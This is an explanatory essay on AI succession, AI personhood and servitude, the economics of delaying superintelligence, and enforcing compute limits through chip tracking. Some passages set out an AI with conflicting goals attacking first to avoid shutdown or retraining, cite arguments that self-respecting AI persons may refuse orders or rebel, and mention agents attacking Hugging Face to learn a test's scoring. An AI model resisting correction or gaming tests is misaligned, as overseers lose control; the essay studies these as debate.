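Another way out is to count AI as part of humanity. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, shows that this depends on what we take ourselves to be. If each of us is a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*, no computer program can be one of us. But if each of us is a mind, an AI with a sufficiently similar mind perhaps could be, and a future in which only such minds survived might not count as our extinction. Someone who wanted her own family to continue would find little comfort in either theory.

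Her wish is the basis of an objection that applies even to a faultless successor. People who defend partiality think we can favour humans without claiming that humans are better than other minds. A mother may love her children without thinking them the best in the school, and she would refuse to exchange them for kinder and cleverer ones. In his 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thinks the only question left to ask someone who proposes to accept their judgement is "Which side are you on?"

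Racists also appeal to loyalty to their own kind, so partiality needs limits. A father may spend his money on his daughter's education, but he may not steal from the neighbours to pay for it. Within such limits, partiality entitles people to go on existing and having children, but not to torment conscious machines or deny them any place in the world. This objection to AI succeeding people holds even if AI is conscious and benevolent.

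Another objection is that people have not consented to being replaced. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* says of the race to replace people with machines, "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." Anthropic once worked with a non-profit group to collect suggestions from about 1,000 Americans for Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended values. But the company decided what to do with the suggestions, and nobody asked the participants whether such a machine should exist. If, over several generations, nearly everyone freely chose to have artificial children, most of this objection would lapse, and only those who refused would still have a complaint.

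The more benevolent an AI is, the harder it is to explain why it would have to replace humanity. A truly benevolent AI would presumably care about what people want, and most people do not want AI to replace them. It would therefore have good reason to leave people room to live, or at least to wait until they asked to be replaced.

### Would willing servants be wronged?

Opposing succession doesn't settle how people should treat the AI they keep. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude to preserve human control, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. This is prudent if Claude is a tool. But if a later model had moral standing, meaning that its interests mattered for its own sake, the company would be designing someone to obey people.

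In 2020, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza discussed a cow in one of Douglas Adams's comic novels that was bred to want to be eaten and recommends parts of itself to diners. In their own example, engineers build a conscious space probe that longs to fly into the sun, and it dies happy, sending back data until it burns. They think its makers still did wrong, because a being that matters as much as a person should be able to appreciate its own worth and question the goals its makers gave it.

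Schwitzgebel went further in a 2025 paper, "Against Designing 'Safe' and 'Aligned' AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)". He argues that anyone with self-respect will refuse some orders, and may rebel if the oppression is bad enough. Designers could therefore make AI persons perfectly safe only by leaving out self-respect, which would amount to creating a race of slaves. Adam Bales makes a related argument from autonomy in "Against Willing Servitude" (2025). The servant does what it wants, but someone else chose its wants to suit themselves. We would object in the same way to parents who edited an embryo so that their daughter would love nothing more than cleaning their house, however happy she was.

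Steve Petersen, a philosopher who has defended robot servitude since 2007, replies that the designer wrongs nobody, because the robot does not exist until the designer makes it. He also argues that nobody chooses their own basic desires, which come from genes and upbringing, and that a robot that loves ironing can spend its life doing what it loves. Petersen is right that a desire can be worth having even if we didn't choose it. But parents usually try to leave a child able to reject what they taught her, while a designer who wants a reliable servant has good reason to prevent the robot from rejecting its desires. Bales's objection is therefore most convincing when the designer makes the servility permanent.

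The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would avoid the problem by building only machines that nobody owes anything to. Schwitzgebel and Garza similarly advise against creating AI whose moral standing is unclear, because people would risk either enslaving persons or sacrificing human interests for machines that feel nothing. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness.

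AI can be kept under human control without being made servile. Newly qualified surgeons work under supervision without losing their self-respect, and an AI with moral standing might reasonably accept correction until people could check its motives. Supervision on those terms would have to loosen once the checks went well, but a company that profited from the AI's obedient labour would have little reason to disclose good results.

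### Rights as a way to peace

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, defend AI rights without appealing to AI welfare. In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), they ask what would keep the peace if some AI systems had goals that conflicted with ours and could make long-term plans to achieve them. People would want to switch off or retrain such a system before it became dangerous. The system would predict this and so have reason to act first.

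Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. The invented payoffs below illustrate the dilemma and how trade could change it.

| What the two sides do | Without trade (humans, AI) | With trade (humans, AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3, 3 | 8, 8 |
| Only humans attack | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
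| Only AI attacks | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Both attack | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, an attacker gets 5 rather than 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 rather than 0 if the other side also attacks. Both sides therefore attack, and each ends up with 1. A legal right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection many countries give animals, would do little to change this, because people might not honour it and it would give neither side much to lose by fighting.

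Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights, though nobody thinks they are conscious. An AI that can own things has a reason to work for pay, and people have a reason to keep buying its work. The deals can start small, so neither side has to trust the other with much at first. Suppose that trade is worth 0.5 a year to each side, and each side values each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's. The trade is then worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 5, in total, which raises the value of peace from 3 to 8. War would end the trade, so either side would now do worse by attacking a peaceful partner than by keeping the peace.

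Trade doesn't guarantee peace even then, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. If *q* is the chance that the other side stays peaceful, keeping the peace is worth 8*q* and attacking is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), so peace is the better choice when *q* is above a quarter. Without trade, attacking is the better choice even if the other side is certain to stay peaceful.

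The arrangement also depends on people having something to sell. With these numbers, the dilemma returns if trade is worth less than 0.2 a year to the AI. A partner that is better at everything can still gain from trade by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest, but the weaker partner may not earn enough to live on. Horses could still do some work after tractors arrived, yet the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 20 million to about 3 million by 1960, because most of them no longer did enough work to cover the cost of their feed.

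Giving AIs property rights could also make gradual disempowerment worse. Salib and Goldstein propose economic rights rather than votes, but wealth buys political influence, as the tobacco industry showed. It is also unclear who would hold the rights. A company can run a thousand copies of one model and delete them the same day, so a court would have to decide which copy owed a debt. Not every dangerous AI would care about money, either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to find out how a test's scoring worked, and offering them payment might not have stopped them. The proposal is most promising for the limited period when AI can plan and bargain but still needs people.

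### What a successionist should want from governments

Even people who are convinced that AI should inherit the world have reason to want a delay. If companies race to build the most capable system, the winner will be the successor, and the race does not select for consciousness or kindness. The mistake could also be permanent, because a civilisation of unconscious machines would have nobody to regret it. Alexander argues that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one we could trust with humanity's fate. Faggella has also called for international governance of AI, so that the successor is not determined by an arms race. If supporters of succession expect the new civilisation to last for millions of years, a delay of a few decades to get it right should seem short to them, though people who are ill today may disagree.

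This reasoning will not persuade everyone who welcomes AI's rise. Effective accelerationists trust competition to produce something good, so they see delay as pure loss. Sutton fears whoever would be in charge of the delay. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he urged a conference in Edmonton to rely on "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. Most critics of succession would be happy with that kind of cooperation, but it needs some way of dealing with those who don't want to cooperate.

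Successionists and their critics could therefore ask governments for the same things for quite a long time. Both have reason to support research on detecting consciousness in machines, and to oppose any irreversible transfer of power before that research produces results. They would disagree about when to stop waiting. A successionist could support a pause only if AI could eventually meet the conditions for ending it, whereas someone who opposes succession out of loyalty to humanity might want a permanent ban on superintelligence even if it passed every test.

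## What would delay cost, and what would it buy?

People who are seriously ill have the most to lose from a delay. If superintelligence could cure them, people would die needlessly in every year of waiting, but a hasty launch could kill far more. Economists and philosophers have tried to weigh these two dangers. Depending on their assumptions, they conclude that society should refuse a 2% risk of extinction or accept a risk above 90%.

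### What a year costs

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That makes some 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Suppose AI would end all deaths as soon as developers launched it, unless it killed everyone at once instead. If the chance of universal death is p₀ today and p₁ in a year's time, launching now saves a share 1 − p₀ of the people alive. Waiting saves (1 − 0.0076) × (1 − p₁), since 0.76% of them die in the meantime. For people now alive, waiting is better when

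p₀ − p₁ > 0.0076 × (1 − p₁)

A year's delay therefore breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.76 percentage points, or slightly less if much risk remains. A fall from 10% to 9.3% is just enough. Anthropic has postponed its next flagship model by at least six weeks. If a six-week delay held up the whole field, a cut of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to break even.

The same calculation sets an upper limit on how long a delay could be justified. If a delay removed the risk completely, AI researchers' median estimate of 10% would justify waiting almost 14 years, and the superforecasters' 0.4% would justify about six months.

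Most of the simplifications in this example exaggerate the cost of waiting, but two of them hide part of it.

| What the example assumes | Why that may be wrong | Which way it tilts the result |
|---|---|---|
| AI ends every death | Accidents, violence and some diseases would continue | Towards speed |
| Every death counts equally | Most people who die in a given year are old, but universal death would also take the children | Towards speed, unless AI would give everyone a very long life |
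| Only people now alive count | Extinction would also prevent all later generations | Towards speed |
| Death is the only disaster | People could survive but lose control for good | Towards speed |
| AI brings nothing except survival | It could also relieve pain and poverty | Towards delay |
| Waiting is otherwise safe | A war, a pandemic or a rival who doesn't stop could do harm in the meantime | Towards delay |

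If AI prevented only half of all deaths, the break-even point would fall to about 0.38 points. Even if cures took ten years to reach patients, a year's delay would still lead to roughly a year's worth of extra deaths, but ten years later.

The benefits people forgo also depend on which AI work stops. If a ban on superintelligence left medical AI alone, people would forgo only the cures that medical AI and human researchers couldn't find without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this kind of medical progress would change his results. He calculates that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of death than they now face over ten years.

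### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from living standards rather than cures. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which an economics journal published the following year, imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works. Society should keep the AI running as long as

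δ × v < g

Here g is the yearly growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. With a 1% risk, δ × v is 0.06, less than the growth rate of 0.10, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, δ × v rises to 0.12, more than the growth rate, and society should never start.

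As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of life matters more, so v rises. Society should switch the AI off when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. v then rises slowly and the AI runs for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but exposes them to a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling however rich people become. The AI then runs for only four and a half years, people end up 57% richer, and the total risk of extinction is 4%. If γ is 3, the risk worth taking falls to 2%.

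Longer life is different, because each extra year gives people more time to enjoy what they already have. In a second model, Jones assumes a single risk at launch and asks how large it can be before society should refuse AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
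|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes the acceptable risk, but halving the death rate raises it to more than a quarter. Most of that increase comes from longer lives alone. In Jones's model without AI, each future year counts 2% less than the one before, and half of that decline is because people die. At that rate, all future years add up to 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years' worth of well-being. If AI halves the death rate, the decline falls to 1.5% a year and the total rises to about 67. A 75% chance of 67 is worth the same as a certain 50, so the longer lives justify a risk of 25%.

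A 10% risk of extinction is therefore far too high if AI only makes people richer, but acceptable if AI also doubles their lifespans. This conclusion depends heavily on a medical forecast that nobody can yet check. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people disagree, and that their view could justify accepting less risk.

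The cut-offs compare using AI now with never using it. A society that would accept a 29% risk if it had no other choice should still wait if two years of research could bring the risk down to 10%. Jones makes this point too, though his models leave out the option of waiting. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the analysis in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and, after correcting an error in the code, found that some were worthwhile.

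Jones (2025) has since estimated the monetary value of safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger comes within the next two decades, Jones finds that spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it could make sense, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if nobody cares about future generations. By comparison, he calculates that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

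One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. Spending that much could replace some of the delay, since more researchers with more computers can finish some work sooner. It can't replace all of the delay, because some faults only show up after a system has been in use for a while.

### Whom to count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) pointed out that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay forgoes a huge amount of good. Yet he concluded that utilitarians should maximise safety rather than speed, because extinction would forfeit all of those lives. If civilisation could last a billion years at a steady size, a year's delay would lose a billionth of its future. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of ten million years.

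His 2026 paper seems to favour the opposite side, but it asks a different question. It considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. Bostrom rejects the comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette and prefers that of a risky operation for a fatal illness, since everyone alive will otherwise die anyway. They have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching at once is then better than never launching as long as

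(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be a third.

Such figures make Bostrom sound more reckless than he is, because they compare launching with never launching, which is a very poor alternative if only people now alive count. When he lets people choose the launch date, many of the answers change. The table shows how long they should wait, depending on the initial risk and how fast research reduces it. With a 10% yearly reduction, a 20% risk falls to 18% after a year.

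| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research barely reduces the risk, people die during the delay for little gain in safety, and if research works very quickly, a short delay is enough.

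These waits are probably too short, even for people who share Bostrom's concern for the living. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. That would be about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his daily figure. Most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will die much later. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the 0.76% death rate implied by his daily figure lengthens the wait from 8 months to about 11 years. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter, because people age while they wait. A 5% risk that falls at the same pace would still not justify any wait.

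Someone who counts future generations would disagree about that 5% risk, but need not want to wait for ever, because a war or an engineered disease could also end civilisation. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), the best time to launch is when research no longer reduces the risk from AI faster than these other dangers build up. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be "a rational gamble for humanity", and noted that people who value only their own survival should accept even more risk. Suppose the other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, an invented figure. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Lowering it from 5% to 4.5% easily meets this standard, but falls short of the 0.76 points needed to justify the delay for people now alive. If the year's research instead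 lowered the risk from 20% to 18%, both groups should wait.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that living people don't care only about themselves. He said they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Another critic suggested asking a politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise led a happy life. Most politicians would surely call this a catastrophe, though nobody now alive would die any sooner. Bostrom replied that he offers his analysis as one part of a wider view, and that while concern for children favours delay, concern for ageing parents favours speed. One participant doubted that people care much about distant generations, since birth rates are falling and most political debate is about the living. The infertility example still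 shows that people want humanity to continue, but not how many years of their own lives they would give up for it.

The living don't all have the same interests either. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. A healthy 25-year-old can wait ten years with little risk of dying, but a woman of 80 probably can't. If governments give extra weight to the worst off, as many people think they should, the best launch date becomes earlier.

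### What the time would be for

Every one of these timing calculations depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that. The best evidence is indirect. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. On the company's own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content. Some of that improvement may have come from the better model rather than the extra months. Training a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions is also much easier than keeping a system correctable when it is cleverer than its operators.

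Regulators have sometimes gained a great deal by waiting. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide and kept asking its distributor for more data. About a year later, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. The United States had only a few cases. But Kelsey's delay helped partly because other countries were already using the drug, which revealed the harm. If the whole world stopped building more capable AI, nobody would collect that kind of evidence, and researchers would have to learn what they could from existing models.

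Bostrom advises moving quickly until a system is ready to launch, then slowing down before deploying it. He expects a "safety windfall" at that stage, because developers can examine the actual system and use its abilities in their research. In one scenario, he assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the following year and 5% a year after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

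The advice depends on the rates assumed in this scenario and on the system being reasonably safe before launch. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so a dangerous system can do harm while its developers are still studying it. If a system could escape, the safest time to pause might be before anyone trains it.

Tests can make a delay more useful if someone acts on the results. When Bostrom adds tests to one of his scenarios, the average wait rises from 1.5 to 3 years, but the risk at launch falls from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, the tests are reassuring often enough to shorten the average wait by two years, and the risk rises slightly. A pause that ends when set conditions are met therefore uses time better than one that ends on a fixed date, though it is hard to write conditions that are strict enough but that a safe system could still meet.

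Time may be worth more to governments than to laboratories. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. ChatGPT was released during that process, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. If gradual disempowerment is the main danger, people will need ways to share the income from automated firms and hold officials accountable, which research on AI models cannot provide. Governments could also waste the extra time, and in the break-even calculation a wasted year is a pure loss.

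The benefit of public debate is even harder to quantify. Debate could address the complaint that a few companies are deciding for everyone, but only if it ends in a decision while people can still choose. It might also lead voters to accept more risk, especially those with a parent who has Alzheimer's.

### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

A pause on training larger models wouldn't necessarily stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better methods. When the pause ended, companies could use this built-up potential, known as an overhang, and AI might make several years' progress at once. Bostrom warns that such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, partly because society would have had no chance to get used to the weaker systems in between. In the extreme case, the pause would last until people could build dangerous AI on home computers, when nobody could control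 it any longer.

The size of the jump after a pause depends on how fast computing and algorithms keep improving during it. Slides by Jones put their combined growth at about tenfold a year. If this growth continued through a two-year pause, the first model afterwards could use a hundred times as much effective computing as the last one before it. If growth slowed to twofold a year because companies had less reason to invest, the increase would be fourfold, equal to about seven months of growth at the tenfold rate. Growth would probably not stop completely, because companies would still buy some chips to run the models they already have.

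Even in the hundredfold case, AI would be no more capable after the pause than it would have been by the same date without one. An overhang can cancel the delay a pause has gained, but it brings superintelligence forward only if companies then race harder than they would have without the pause. The added danger comes from the sudden jump in capability, and governments could reduce it by ending the pause in stages. If they let companies triple the computing power used for their largest models every six months, a hundredfold increase would take about two years, roughly the pace of progress before the pause. Researchers and the public could then gain experience with the intermediate systems.

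Governments could also limit the supply of chips during the pause, which would leave developers less catching up to do afterwards but would raise the price of computing for hospitals and universities too. Better methods are harder to restrict because a researcher can discover one without training a large model. A company that kept such a method secret could make a much bigger advance than the limits on computing were meant to allow.

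## Could limits on AI be enforced?

A speed limit, a pause or a ban would have little effect if governments couldn't tell who was breaking it. Researchers and their methods are hard to police, but chips are easier to track, so most enforcement plans start with compute, the computing work used to train or run AI, which engineers count in operations (FLOP).

### Why governments would count chips

Training a frontier model takes too many operations for ordinary computers. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that it may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison, draw about 10 megawatts day and night, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes, and need heavy cooling equipment.

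Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors and that three firms make the fast memory they need. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore count nearly every new AI chip before anyone installed it.

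Counting chips works much better for controlling the training of AI models than for controlling their use. Barnett notes that a finished model can run on a few chips, and that nobody knows how to prove to another country that a developer has deleted every copy. Enforcement therefore works best before a dangerous model exists.

The best-known compute threshold is in European law. As *Beyond Training* (2026) explains, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties, if training took more than 10^25 operations. An H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so the threshold corresponds to

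10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days

Ten thousand chips would reach it in 29 days.

By about mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models above this threshold, including GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25), Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25) and xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26). It could not rule out another 22. When a company publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's test scores, and such estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about two. Regulators who want to apply a threshold strictly will need the companies' own records.

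Exceeding the European threshold is legal, but some proposals would ban training above a set limit. Those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The lowest would have outlawed GPT-4, while the highest would allow a model trained with twice as much compute as Grok-3.

### How inspectors could check

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to an agreed limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides it into confirming that known data centres are used as their owners declare and making sure that nobody has a hidden one.

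A chip registry would record each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. Officials could notice when chips went missing, but they would not learn what the others were computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that tracking chips from manufacture is more effective than searching for undeclared data centres later. Governments could start registering new chips fairly soon, but registering those already sold would take longer. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips to an owner. It had matched only 15% to a particular site, but it was looking only for large sites.

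Data centres could also report their large training runs. These reports would show regulators what honest companies were doing and give auditors claims to test, though a company with a secret data centre could leave it out. Auditors could repeat part of a declared run on a trusted computer and check whether a site's total declared work matched its power use. Companies could start reporting now, but Baker and colleagues say the methods for catching false reports still have unsolved technical problems.

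On-site inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and compare what they saw with the reports. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would keep declared sites under continuous verification and turn off any chips whose use inspectors could not confirm. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses round-the-clock surveillance at nuclear sites. Inspections need little new technology, but they need the host government's permission, and governments may refuse to open military sites. Inspections are also easier to evade when owners can predict them. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the American bill asks only for "periodic" audits, which could leave owners time to move incriminating equipment.

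Satellite images and electricity records can help find sites that nobody declared. In one small test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building, whereas the cooling units of a 1-megawatt site look like those on a supermarket or hospital. Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power at a steady rate. Governments can use satellites today without anyone's consent, but the images can't show what a data centre is computing.

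The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the arithmetic above.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Could outsiders find the site? | Time to complete 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, and it would be difficult to hide | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly, unless the owner hides it | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much less often, since it resembles ordinary commercial buildings | 9.5 months |
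| 100 | 0.1 MW | Hardly ever, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

Chips could also help verify their own location. In a "ping" check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, describes how he and his colleagues compared several ways to locate chips. They judged only pings and physical inspections to be accurate and secure enough. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

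In March 2026, the American chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports a demonstration of chip tracking on Nvidia's H100s. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Foundation for American Innovation accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which needs more research, but argues that faking the location of many thousands of chips would be hard.

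Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. The act would give officials up to a year to require security measures on exported chips. It would do little to enforce a limit on American developers, since most AI chips are in American data centres and are not exported. It also deals with where chips are, not what they do, and according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, it does not require a remote off switch.

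Checking what a chip computes is much harder. Chips could keep secure logs of their work, or inspectors could attach devices that record the data passing between chips. Baker and colleagues think these methods could eventually provide strong evidence, but that people could probably get around them until much more research is done. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away.

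Whistleblowers can reveal things that no instrument detects, such as a false report or a secret laboratory. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower protection ready to introduce because it needs no new technology and has precedents. The American government already pays people who expose financial fraud, and a bill would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. But nobody can predict how many people will speak up, especially where the state punishes those who do. Small sites also employ fewer people who might talk.

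### Why the limits would weaken

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, work that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^25 ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10^23, in three years. Ten thousand chips could do that in about a day, and 100 chips in three and a half months.

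| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What takes 10^25 today will take, in three years | When 1,000 chips could do it in 29 days | When one chip could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^23 | In 2.1 years | In 6.1 years |
| Tenfold | 10^22 | In 1 year | In 2.9 years |
| Sixtyfold | 4.6 × 10^19 | In 7 months | In 1.6 years |

The table assumes that chips get no faster, so it understates how hard inspection would be. But progress might slow if a limit on training stopped researchers from trying new methods at full scale. Barnett thinks governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would have to restrict some research too. He suggests interviewing researchers regularly, and notes that so few people can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without being noticed. Monitoring researchers might work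 while people do the research, but it would be far less effective once AI could do it.

A government would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold to cover the same capabilities, while regulators with limited staff would want to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. Lowering the threshold would cover many more models, some of them harmless.

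Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites. With good enough connections between them, ten sites with 1,000 chips each could do the work of one site with 10,000. Each would look like an ordinary commercial building from above. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller sites or limiting how much memory unmonitored sites can have. Either measure would make enforcement more expensive and affect more people who had nothing to do with frontier AI.

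A model can also become more capable after training, for instance by working longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* finds that every existing threshold regime bases its duties on training compute, and that none counts the compute models use afterwards. This gap is growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute grew 2.6-fold. Barnett adds, however, that if dangerous capabilities needed a lot of this extra compute, only large sites could provide it, which inspectors might already be monitoring.

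Smuggling adds to the number of chips that officials can't find. Tavenner quotes an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips matched the H100 and worked together, they could complete 10^25 operations in about 15 hours. The chips are probably scattered, and the estimate is uncertain because investigators know only about the smuggling they have detected. But a hidden project would need far fewer. Even if a registry located 99.9% of the world's 20 million chips, 20,000 would still be missing, twice as many as the 29-day run needs. Export controls can be useful even if they only make smuggling expensive, but a ban on dangerous training would need much better records.

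Openly released models could make some limits pointless. The best of them are usually only months behind the leading models, and the largest take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Governments can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, though they can restrict later releases. If a leading model turned out to be dangerous, governments might have only a few months to stop developers from openly releasing an equivalent.

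### Can a law define superintelligence?

Compute is only a rough guide to what people fear, so a legislature might prefer to ban the dangerous capability itself. Sanders and Casar's definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any AI that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", including systems that fall short of superintelligence in the usual sense. A prosecutor could argue that today's models already qualify, since they translate, write programs and prove theorems. The developer could reply that in November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own office work, and none met its standard for an employee. More generally, regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough capabilities become unacceptable, as TechRadar notes in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented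 threat' and 'national emergency'*.

The bill also covers AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". This ability is closer to the real danger, but nobody can safely test for it by letting an AI try. Regulators would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers or avoiding shutdown, and experts would disagree about how strong that evidence was.

Governments have regulated dangerous things before anyone built them. Nuclear inspectors, for example, look for missing uranium or plutonium, and treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough to make a bomb. A compute limit works in a similar way, except that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold every year. A limit fixed permanently in law would soon be out of date, so an agency would need the power to change it.

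Regulators could also use test results or the automation of research to decide when a limit should apply. The advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins and inspectors can check it. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that compute is a poor measure of risk, partly because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model. The report recommends using compute, if at all, as a first filter to decide which companies deserve closer attention.

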